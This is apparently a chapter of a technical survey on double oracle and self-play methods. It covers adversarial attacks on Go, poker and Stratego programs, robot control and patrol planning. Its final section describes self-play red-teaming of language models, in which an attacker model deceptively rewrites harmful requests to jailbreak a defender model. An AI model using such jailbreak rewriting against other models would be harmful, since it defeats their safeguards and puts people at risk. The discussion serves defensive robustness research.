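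Published audits vary in how thoroughly they search for a strong attacker. *NashPG* (2025), which proposes an equilibrium-finding method, trains one new PPO attacker for 10,000 updates against each saved policy in its larger games. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers with different starting weights and methods, and uses the highest of their payoffs. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker for each seat at the table against Solly, their program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the smallest two-player version, the attacker won 56 per cent of 1,000 hands. A larger attacker network did no better, which is somewhat reassuring, but a larger network trained in the same way can get stuck on the same strategy.

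### An attacker that searches

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, built a stronger attacker by combining reinforcement learning with search. The published version, *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), gives it the name ISMCTS-BR, short for information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response. A neural network suggests actions and estimates payoffs, and the search looks ahead using the defender's own policy. To choose one action, the attacker goes through these steps:

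1. Calculate how likely each hidden state is, such as each hand of cards the defender might hold, and draw one at random.
2. Play forward from there. On the attacker's turns, pick actions that have done well so far, or that the network recommends and the search has rarely tried. On the defender's turns, take an action from the defender's policy.
3. Stop at the first situation that is new to the search. Its payoff is the real one if the game is over and the network's estimate otherwise.
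4. Update the average payoff of every action along the way.
5. Repeat all this many times, then choose an action according to how often the search tried each one.

Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the search's choices and its estimates match the final results, which improves the next search.

The first step uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose a poker player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, always bets on a strong one, and bets on a weak one a quarter of the time. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8$. The calculation is exact, so the method works only if the list of hidden states fits in memory. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so this step is unnecessary there.

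In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare the attacker with an exact best response. The attacker earned 98 per cent of the best possible payoff against random play in Leduc poker and 90 per cent in two-player limit Texas hold'em. It earned between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent against rough approximations of an equilibrium in seven small games. The results depended on the implementation. Against a hold'em player who always calls, a very simple opponent, the 2020 version earned only 69 per cent and the 2022 version 97 per cent. Exact calculation is also much faster where it is possible. In Leduc poker it took 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds for the learned attacker.

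In large games, the method's lower bound on exploitability can be far below the true value. Timbers and colleagues trained two Go agents in the style of AlphaZero, which learns by playing itself and searches before each move. The attacker won about 20 per cent of games against one agent and 40 per cent against the other. The agent that looked less exploitable was the weaker player, winning only 23 per cent of their direct games. When Timbers and colleagues instead trained attackers in stages, against an agent that searched very little at first and then progressively more, the win rate rose to around 90 per cent. (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives the staged results as 90 per cent against an agent without search and 65 per cent against one with full search.) Either way, the first estimates were much too low, so they were a poor basis for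 ranking the two agents.

In chess, the 2020 version of the attacker learned to beat an early checkpoint of an AlphaZero-style agent but failed against every later one. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from. Yet the finished agent was not hard to beat, since it could not defeat the standard engine Stockfish above level 5.

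### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It played weak early checkpoints first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. Like ISMCTS-BR, it used its opponent's network to predict the opponent's replies during search.

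The first attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's. It tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and found a different attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence until shortly before the capture, often one move before. The attacker loses to amateurs, but a human expert learned the attack from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

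In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47 per cent of games, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found another ring attack on KataGo and an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. KataGo's developer added positions from both to the training data, which cut the ring attack's win rate from 65 to 3 per cent and the gift attack's from 91 to 0 per cent. After further training, an older attacker learned another ring attack that beat the patched program. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, a different network design, and ring attacks beat that too.

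### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker levelled off, then trained the attacker against the new defender. Each defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, as long as it searched at least 16 positions per move. With 256 positions, it won more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it had trained against.

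The final defender still lost games to new attackers. The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 42 per cent of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without access to the intermediate defenders. One started from an early checkpoint that predates the ring attack, but it still learned a ring attack and won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions.

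In this table, search is the number of positions the defender examines per move, and compute is the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Search | Attacker | Compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | First ring attacker | 10% | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | First ring attacker | 10% | 72% |
| Patched, May 2023 | 4,096 | First ring attacker, trained further | 13% | 47% |
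| Patched, December 2023 | 512 | Gift attacker | 6% | 91% |
| Patched, May 2024 | 65,536 | Later ring attacker | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth attacker | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth attacker | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | New attacker, early start | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | New attacker, early start | 5% | 4% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | New attacker, from first ring attacker | 9% | 91% |
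| After nine rounds | 4,096 | New attacker, from first ring attacker | 9% | 5% |

The arms race did help the defender. Neither of the two new attackers did well once the defender searched more, whereas the first ring attacker had beaten the original KataGo at every level of search. The 42 per cent is also below the 50 per cent that a copy of the defender would score. It is still a bad result for the defender, because the attacker wins by provoking a blunder that any amateur could avoid.

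The original KataGo network, before any hardening, won 66 per cent of games against the final defender when both searched 4,096 positions. It did better than the ninth attacker, although it was not designed as an attacker. The defender had lost some of its ordinary strength, which an audit using only specialised attackers would not have revealed.

The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, but the ninth attacker beat every defender in the series. Stopping before the ninth could therefore have made those defenders seem robust. Tseng and colleagues think the weak attackers had probably got stuck improving the first attack that partly worked.

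### What the Go results imply for double oracle

The arms race differed from double oracle in how it trained the defender and when it stopped. The defender played 82 per cent of its training games against itself and 18 per cent against the latest attacker. Games from earlier rounds stayed in its training data, which probably helped it remember old attacks, but nobody computed an equilibrium mixture over all the attackers. The result was a single network instead of a mixture. The series ended when the computing budget ran out, whereas double oracle would have continued because the ninth attacker succeeded.

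Using an equilibrium mixture might have made less difference than one would expect. In most rounds, the latest attacker beat every defender trained so far. An equilibrium would then put much of the attacker's probability on that policy, so the next defender would face much the same opponent as in the arms race. Choosing a defender at random would not have helped either, because the ninth attacker beat them all.

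Double oracle would also have depended on the same attacker training. When the fifth attacker failed to make progress, a loop that accepted it as a best response could have stopped and certified the fifth defender. Better searches for attackers require a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days to train, compared with only 282 for the defenders. Training three attackers per round would have taken about 15,300 GPU-days, roughly 70 per cent of the compute used to train the original KataGo network.

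The Go results show that a defender can beat every attacker it has seen and still lose to the next one, but they don't show that double oracle fails. To a human, the ring attacks are all the same trick, and someone who can stop one can stop the rest, but the networks learned to stop each version separately. If trained defenders generalise this way, the double oracle loop may need many more rounds than the number of distinct strategies suggests.

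Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both name PSRO as a possible remedy, but no published work up to late 2026 appears to have trained a Go defender with PSRO and then attacked it with new opponents. The closest work is *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games with ring patterns, this network cut the first ring attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But defending against a known attacker is easier than defending against new ones, and KataGo's developers had already done it.

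### Training against a population

Some direct evidence on populations comes from much simpler games. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained one defender against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between the defender and the opponents, and every policy trained for the same number of steps. They then froze the defender and trained new attackers against it for up to twice as long. They tested five defenders this way, with three attackers against each.

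In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score by tagging each other with a beam, a new attacker needed on average less than 60 per cent of the defender's training steps to outperform a defender trained by self-play. The attacker generally needed more steps when the defender had trained against a larger population of opponents, and with 80 opponents it needed almost twice as many as against self-play. But training 80 opponents as well as the defender takes 81 times as much computation as training the defender alone. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation can be worthwhile if the defender has far more computing power than the attacker or can limit how often an attacker may query the policy.

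With longer training, attackers did beat the population-trained defenders on average. Against self-play defenders, attackers got worse on average after 20 million steps, probably because their training was unstable. Ranking the defenses by the attackers' final results would therefore make self-play look safer, even though attackers needed more compute to first beat the population-trained defenders.

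In Simple Push, a game about reaching or guarding a hidden target, training against two opponents was clearly better than self-play, but 16 opponents were no better than two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a few high-level strategies. Their method, too, differs from double oracle, because it keeps changing its opponents instead of freezing them and doesn't calculate an equilibrium.

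*PoolFlip* (2025) uses PSRO to train a defender for a computer-security game, then tests it on attack patterns missing from its training. The defender performed best when the timing of a new attack was a multiple of the timing it had trained on. These attackers were hand-written variants, so the test is easier than one with attackers trained to beat this defender.

### A worked audit

Suppose a double oracle loop has finished with payoffs between −1 and 1, a reported worst case of 0.30, and a tolerance of 0.05. The following plan tests the finished policy with twelve attackers. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the Go results suggest that the attackers' starting point and budget both matter.

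| Starting point | Training method | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | PPO with memory | 3 |
| Random weights | A different method, with search if possible | 3 |
| An early, weak attacker from the loop | PPO with memory | 3 |
| The strongest attacker from the loop | PPO with memory | 3 |

The frozen defender includes its mixture probabilities, its memory and any search it does before acting, all set as they will be in use. Tseng and colleagues at first trained their attackers against KataGo with different settings from the ones used in their tests, and the attackers did much worse in the tests than in training.

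Each attack method should first beat an earlier defender with a known weakness. If it can't, its failure against the final defender is little evidence that the defender is robust. Passing this test is not enough, as the chess result shows. Attackers should also train in stages, starting against weaker versions of the defender, because otherwise they may never win a game to learn from.

**Budgets should be set in advance.** Each of the twelve runs should get 5 per cent of the compute that the whole loop used, which comes to 60 per cent. Two of them should then continue to 25 per cent each, which brings the total to 100 per cent. One should be the strongest run, and the other should be chosen at random because slow starters can succeed late. The first ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

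It also helps to test the policy against opponents that take little effort to add, including every attacker stored during the loop, earlier versions of the defender if the game allows it, ordinary strong players, and a human expert. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another low-effort check, MADRID, which searches for situations where a policy plays badly and doesn't require training an attacker.

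The attacker with the highest measured payoff among twelve was probably also lucky, so its payoff needs to be measured again on about 3,000 new episodes, the same number as for a single cell of the payoff table.

The report should plot the defender's payoff against the attacker's compute for all twelve runs, including the failures. Timbers and colleagues describe two Leduc poker policies with almost the same exploitability, 1.01 and 1. One was an approximate equilibrium strategy and the other always folded, but only the training curves showed that the equilibrium strategy was much harder to exploit. The report should also describe how the best attacker wins. At one stage, the gift attacker learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the program scored them early. Tseng and colleagues had to count such games as losses before it learned a real attack.

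Auditors should decide in advance what result would reopen the loop. If the reported worst case and the audit's estimate may each be off by 0.05, a payoff below $0.30 - 0.05 - 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.15$ is clear evidence of a missed attack. The attacker is then added to the payoff table. Solving the table again may be enough, as it was for the missed attack a3 in the four-by-four game. If not, the loop continues with new best responses.

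If all twelve independent attackers fail to get below 0.15, the audit rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only attacks that each run had more than about a 22 per cent chance of finding. If the audit reopens the double oracle loop, the defender then trains against these attackers, so the next audit needs twelve new ones.

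## What experiments with trained best responses have found

The double oracle loop trains two new policies in every round, whereas self-play keeps training the same policy against its latest version. With the same amount of computing, self-play can therefore train its policy for much longer. The loop is worth using only if a better choice of opponents makes up for the shorter training.

### Exact exploitability in five games

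Rudolph and colleagues compared PSRO with self-play in five games where a program can compute exploitability exactly. Most earlier studies had either measured exploitability in Leduc poker, which has only 936 decision points, or played programs against each other in larger games. The five games have between 6 and 27 million decision points. One is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges of the board) in which the players cannot see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell picks again in the classical versions but loses the turn in the abrupt versions.

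Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the gap. A score of 0 means equilibrium. Because payoffs run from −1 to 1, a score of 1 means a perfect opponent wins every game from either side.

Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms. PSRO represented the double oracle family. NFSP trains responses to the average of all past opponents, and ESCHER approximates counterfactual regret minimisation. The other four use self-play: R-NaD, PPO, a PPO variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings from three random starts, which took 5,250 runs. They then used another 1,750 runs to repeat the five best combinations from ten new starts, so that a lucky run could not decide the comparison. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study took more than 345,000 processor hours.

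PPO, PPG and MMD did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases. PSRO was "largely noncompetitive" and did poorly in three of the four board games. In the fourth, classical dark Hex, it found an exact equilibrium from some random starts but not from others with the same settings. The first player in that game has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so PSRO needed only one good policy rather than a mixture.

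Another test varied how many episodes PSRO used for each response. In this table, "best tenth" is the value that the exploitability of the best 10 per cent of settings was at or below.

| Game | Best tenth, 125 to 8,000 episodes | Median | Best tenth, 2,500 to 160,000 episodes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
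| Classical phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

With the same 10 million steps, MMD reached about 0.14 in classical phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex.

Training each response for longer made PSRO perform worse, probably because it left too few rounds. If a game takes about ten steps, 10 million steps amount to a million games. That is enough for six responses trained on 160,000 games each, or three rounds with two responses per round. With 1,000 games per response, PSRO could run for hundreds of rounds, but each response would be weak. Lanctot and colleagues used up to 250,000 games per round even in Leduc poker, a far smaller game.

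The choice of oracle may also have worsened PSRO's results. Rudolph and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which estimates the payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Each policy is therefore deterministic apart from a little random exploration, so nearly all the unpredictability has to come from the mixture. A mixture of a few deterministic policies is easy to exploit when the equilibrium needs many, as in the guess-the-string game.

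Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only the original PSRO and none of its dozens of variants. Four of their five games resemble each other, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps. PSRO might catch up with more training or better oracles. But their results remove one common reason for using it, the belief that self-play cannot work in games with hidden information.

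### Self-play that settles down

That belief came from a real failure. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock too often learns to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again. MMD dampens this cycle. At each decision point, it changes the current policy $\pi_t$ to the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, d(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \frac{d(\pi, \pi_t)}{\eta},$$

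where $q(a)$ is the estimated payoff of action $a$ and $d$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term rewards good actions. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, usually one that picks every action with equal probability. The third keeps each change small. If $\rho$ is uniform, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \big( \pi_t(a)\, e^{\eta q(a)} \big)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)} .$$

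With $\alpha = 0$, this is the multiplicative weights method, whose average policy approaches an equilibrium while its latest policy may keep cycling. A positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent smaller than 1, which moves the probabilities closer together. Suppose a player chooses paper three times as often as rock, and both are currently equally good. With $\alpha\eta = 0.1$, one update lowers the ratio from 3 to about 2.7, whereas with $\alpha = 0$ it would stay at 3.

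The pull towards even probabilities also biases the result, because most equilibria have uneven probabilities. Some error will remain unless the pull weakens over the course of training.

PPO has similar features, since its clipping limits the size of each change and an optional bonus rewards entropy. Rudolph and colleagues found that the policy-gradient methods did best on average when the weight on this bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven widely used software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. A researcher who compares PSRO with PPO at its default settings may therefore be using a badly tuned baseline.

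Some theory supports this kind of self-play. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that one policy-gradient method approaches the equilibrium of a regularised game, which has an extra term like the pull towards $\rho$. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one, so a user still has to identify that policy.

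### Ataraxos and the limits of winning

Regularised self-play has also worked in a much larger game. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, and learns what an enemy piece is only when it meets one of their own in battle. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the game by self-play and searches before each move. Its training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, and gradually reduces both.

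Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Its self-play training took 163 million games and one week on 16 GPUs, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. According to Sokota and colleagues, that is about a five-hundredth of the computing cost of the previous major effort, which did not reach the level of top human players.

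They also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which has 8 pieces per player. It won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. A parallel version of PSRO had earlier been among the strongest programs for this variant. The two faced different opponents, so their results are not directly comparable.

None of this establishes how exploitable Ataraxos is, because a strong program can still be exploitable. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that predicts people's habits and always plays the move that beats its prediction may win most of its games against people. But it is as exploitable as a program can be, because anyone who has its code can make the same prediction and beat it every time.

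The match partly tested Ataraxos for weaknesses. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to his play, had three weeks to look for flaws, and earned a bonus for each win or draw. Counting draws as half, he scored 15 per cent. A copy of Ataraxos would score 50 per cent against it, so his result gives no evidence of exploitability. But 20 games is a very short search for weaknesses. The attackers that Wang and colleagues trained against Go programs needed far more games to find a winning strategy, and they beat programs that no human could beat by ordinary play.

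When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too quickly during training, their program improved fast at first, but its play lost its randomness. It then stopped learning and, despite its early gains in strength, was often easy to exploit.

### Robots with disturbed observations and actions

GRAD, the version of PSRO that Liang and colleagues built for robots, provides the most direct evidence on adversarial inputs. They tested it on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. For each method, they trained ten agents from different random starts, then trained attackers from scratch against the finished agents. They reported the agent with the median reward under attack, averaging each reward over 100 episodes.

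The table shows how far GRAD's reward exceeded that of the earlier defences. Temporally coupled attacks are those whose perturbations can change only gradually.

| The attacker disturbs | Ordinary attacks | Temporally coupled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | no overall figure | 45% on average |
| Actions | 17% on the humanoid | 40% on the humanoid |
| Both | more than 20% on the humanoid | at least 10%, and 30% on several robots |

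GRAD's rewards without an attack were similar to those of the other methods, so it did not buy robustness with much worse ordinary performance.

Some of the 45 per cent, however, may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, and for 20 million on the ant and humanoid. The main baselines, which alternately train an agent and its latest attacker, trained for 2 million steps on some robots and 10 million on others, depending on difficulty. If the hopper, walker and half-cheetah counted as easy, GRAD had five times as much training on those three and twice as much on the other two. Running the baselines for as many steps as GRAD would settle this, and it would be practical, since GRAD took about 20 to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

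GRAD also did better than a baseline that comes close to isolating the effect of the double oracle loop. This baseline alternates between training the agent and training the attacker, using the same temporally coupled attacks as GRAD. Apart from the training budget, the main difference is that GRAD trains against a mixture of all attackers so far, while the baseline trains only against the latest. None of the baselines uses the strongly regularised self-play that did best in the hidden-information games.

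Liang and colleagues present GRAD as evidence for treating robustness as a game. Their case does not depend on PSRO, and they suggest that other game-solving algorithms might scale better.

#### How strong were the test attackers?

The new attackers used the same method as the attackers in GRAD's training. For attacks on observations, a network first chooses how the agent's behaviour should change, and a second step finds the perturbation that produces this change. Agents trained with GRAD may therefore withstand this method better than others.

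Another experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that some attackers were far from the best possible. They gradually relaxed the limit on how quickly the perturbation could change. Relaxing the limit only adds possible attacks, so the agent's true worst-case reward can only stay the same or fall. Yet an earlier defence called WocaR-PPO earned more reward as the limit was relaxed. The attackers in the looser settings must therefore have missed available attacks, and the rewards measured there are higher than the true worst case.

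Liang and colleagues also tried a different limit, which applies to the average perturbation over the last ten steps. These are the rewards under that attack:

| Robot | Best baseline | GRAD | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| Half-cheetah | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
| Ant | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

The average margin is 19 per cent, less than half the 45 per cent in the main test. On the half-cheetah, the reward difference of 211 is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

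Liang and colleagues also tested the agents on changes to the robot itself, which were outside the threat model. When they limited the motor in the half-cheetah's back, which they had not done in training, GRAD's reward fell by more than three quarters, from 6,047 to 1,369. The better of two versions of another robust method earned 1,143 under the same limit.

### Ranger patrols with uncertain poachers

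The double oracle algorithm is also commonly used in security planning, where a defender has to divide limited resources between many places and an attacker can easily avoid predictable plans. Xu and colleagues used it to plan patrols against poachers. Their algorithm, MIRROR, uses regret as the payoff, meaning how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the conditions that occurred.

Their simulated poachers set snares in square $i$ of a park with probability

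$$\mathrm{logistic}\Big( z_i + \beta\, a_i + \eta \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} a_j \Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the patrol effort there in the previous period and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The coefficient $\beta$ is negative because patrols deter poachers, and $\eta$ is positive because some poachers move to neighbouring squares. Xu and colleagues found both effects in seven years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The attractiveness $z_i$ of each square is uncertain, so nature, the fictional opponent, chooses it from a range.

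#### Perturbing the parameters

Both oracles used deep reinforcement learning, which was unreliable. Xu and colleagues noticed that the policy trained for one set of parameters sometimes did worse on those parameters than a policy trained for another set. When the objective is regret, a poor policy may be both a bad plan and a bad standard of comparison for other policies.

If the policy trained for parameters $z$ preserves 100 animals and the rangers' current mixture preserves 95, the regret appears to be 5. But if a policy trained for slightly different parameters preserves 110 animals under $z$, the true regret is at least 15.

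MIRROR therefore adds a step to each round. After nature's oracle returns a set of parameters, the program makes several slightly altered copies, trains a ranger policy for each copy, and adds all the policies and parameters to the payoff table. Every policy is then tested on every set of parameters, so a policy can be useful against parameters it wasn't trained on. A useless policy does little harm, because the solver gives it no weight. Xu and colleagues stress that testing policies and solving the table take little computation. Training takes more, and with five altered copies, each round needs seven training runs instead of two.

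#### Results and how they were measured

Xu and colleagues simulated parks of 25 to 100 squares, each one kilometre across, and ran the loop for at most ten rounds. They varied the length of the planning period, the size of the park, the patrol budget, the strength of deterrence, the distribution of wildlife and the amount of uncertainty, and averaged 30 trials for each setting. The baselines included a random plan, a plan for the middle of each uncertain range, and two forms of adversarial training without the double oracle loop. MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, and its advantage grew with the length of the planning period.

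This result is partly due to how Xu and colleagues measured maximum regret. They computed it from the final payoff table, which contained only the policies and parameters they had already found. MIRROR's mixture minimises the maximum regret in such a table and could include the baseline policies, so it could hardly do worse than the baselines. The size of its advantage still indicates how much mixing helps, but a stricter test would use new parameters and policies newly trained for them. The true maximum regret may be higher than reported for every method, because nobody searched for worse parameters after the loop ended.

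The simulation may also exaggerate deterrence. The fitted values of $\beta$ ranged from −0.04 to −0.31, while the experiments used −5 by default. The units of patrol effort may differ, so the two are not strictly comparable.

### Patrols planned with a generative model

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) replaces the formula for poachers' behavior with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates realistic examples by removing noise step by step. On real poaching data, the model's forecasts had an average squared error of 23.46, compared with 24.40 for linear regression. Because the forecasts are imperfect, the paper's algorithm, DiffOracle, lets an adversary, called nature, choose any distribution of snares within a fixed KL divergence of the model's distribution.

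Nature's best response then has an explicit formula. If $p(z)$ is the model's probability of snare pattern $z$ and $U(z)$ is the rangers' expected payoff against it, nature chooses probabilities proportional to

$$p(z)\, e^{-\gamma U(z)},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ lets nature move further from the forecast. Suppose two patterns are equally likely and give the rangers payoffs of 1 and 3. With $\gamma = 1$, the worse pattern's probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and the expected payoff falls from 2 to about 1.24. The rangers' best response is also manageable, because the analysis assumes that each extra hour of patrol in a place helps less than the one before. A standard optimisation method can then find the best plan without reinforcement learning.

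The experiments tested DiffOracle on synthetic data and on records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, each with two patrol budgets and five random starts. The park data consisted of maps with 20 squares each, with 532 maps for training, 62 for choosing settings and 31 for testing. Across the four combinations of dataset and budget, DiffOracle lowered average regret by 62 to 74 per cent compared with planning for the forecast alone, and lowered the worst regret on the test data by 59 to 79 per cent.

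A second comparison is more informative about the double oracle loop. Another method used the same forecasts and the same kind of worst-case distribution, but alternated between improving the rangers' plan and nature's reply. It ran five times from different starts and mixed the five plans with equal probability. DiffOracle clearly beat it, so the improvement comes partly from how the loop builds its mixture and not only from planning for the worst case.

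These regrets come from data outside the training set, so they are better evidence than regrets from the algorithm's own table. But they are not worst cases over all poachers, because the recorded poachers had responded to past patrols and could not react to DiffOracle's plans. The convergence theorem also does not quite cover the experiments. It requires the number of samples to grow each round, with about 300 times as many in round 10 as in round 1. The experiments used 500 in every round.

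### Security alerts and capture the flag

The alert-checking system that Tong and colleagues trained faces an attacker who can react. An alert of type $t$ costs $C_t$ to investigate, and the defender can spend at most $B$ per period. If $n_t$ is the number of alerts of type $t$ that the defender checks, then

$$\sum_t C_t\, n_t \le B .$$

The attacker has a similar budget for launching attacks and wins whenever the defender checks none of the alerts an attack has caused. Tong and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the full state of the system, knows the defender's policy and remembers earlier inspections. A real attacker probably knows less, which can only leave the defender better off because the game is zero-sum.

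Tong and colleagues tested the method on intrusion detection, using the open-source program Suricata, and on fraud detection, using a detector trained on data. Its policies did better than the alternatives in both settings, and in nearly all cases they still did better when some of the assumptions did not hold, such as the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's budget. These comparisons support using the method to rank alerts, though they cover only the types of attack in the model.

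The capture-the-flag study by Frost and colleagues covers even fewer attacks, but its program tries all three of the attackers' rules. Its counts of captured flags are therefore true worst cases for those rules, apart from simulation error. The capture-the-flag study by Aggarwal and How minimises regret instead, so its results cannot be converted into a number of flags saved.

### Exploitability, regret and reward under attack

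The studies measure different things, and some of their errors point in opposite directions.

| Study | Measure | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | Exact exploitability | The true distance from equilibrium in five games |
| Sokota and colleagues | Match results and ratings | Strength against particular opponents |
| Liang and colleagues | Reward under newly trained attackers | An upper limit on the worst-case reward |
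| Xu and colleagues | Maximum regret in the final payoff table | A lower limit on the true maximum regret |
| DiffOracle | Regret on test data | Performance against poachers who do not adapt |
| Tong and colleagues | Comparison with other ways of ranking alerts | Relative performance under the modelled attacks |
| Frost and colleagues | Flags captured under the best of three rules | The worst case for those three rules |

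GRAD's true worst-case reward may be lower than reported, and MIRROR's true regret may be higher. Apart from sampling error, a better search could only make these results look worse. Only the study by Rudolph and colleagues measures exploitability exactly, and it is also the one in which PSRO did worst.

The double oracle loop seems to help most clearly when good best responses take little compute to find. DiffOracle uses a formula for one player's response and solves an easy optimisation problem for the other's, and it beat simple alternation. In the hidden-move board games, each response was a large learning problem, and 10 million steps were not enough to solve many of them. GRAD's responses also took a lot of compute, but it still did well, though with more training than its main rivals.

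Someone choosing a method for a new problem could test this with, say, 20 million steps per method. Ten rounds of PSRO would train 20 responses for a million steps each, minus the steps needed to estimate the payoff table. Regularised self-play could train the defender and the attacker for 10 million steps each. New attackers should then train against each finished defender for the same number of steps. If PSRO's defender does not hold up better, regularised self-play is the better choice for that problem because it is simpler.

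## Language models as attackers and defenders

Researchers who train language models to resist hostile prompts have mostly used self-play instead of the double oracle loop. One model, the attacker, writes a prompt $p$, and a second, the defender, replies with an answer $a$. A third model, the judge, gives the exchange a score $r(p,a)$, which the defender is trained to raise and the attacker to lower. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the defender to produce a harmful answer it would normally refuse to give.

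In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites requests deceptively while keeping their meaning. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless. The defender loses points for harmful answers, for complying with harmful prompts and for refusing harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

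### The defender moves second

If the defender with two detectors could see the attack first, it would always run the right one and score 1 instead of 1/2. A language model is in this better position because it reads the prompt before answering. The value of the game is

$$v = \min_p \max_a \, r(p,a),$$

and a defender that gives the highest-scoring answer to every prompt achieves it without randomising.

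Mixing may still help in two situations. First, trained models are imperfect, and two of them may fail on different prompts. The defender's best strategy in the restricted game may then be a mixture. (The defender could instead run both models and refuse whenever either one refuses, but it would then refuse more often.) Second, the right reply may depend on something the prompt doesn't reveal. Suppose a student and a poisoner would ask the same question, and the attacker chooses which of them asks it. The defender scores 1 for answering the student or refusing the poisoner, and −1 otherwise. Always answering or always refusing scores −1 in the worst case, while choosing between them by a fair coin toss guarantees an average of 0.

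There are too many possible prompts for an exact oracle. Language models read and write text as tokens, or word pieces, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Both players' best responses therefore have to come from training or from a limited search.

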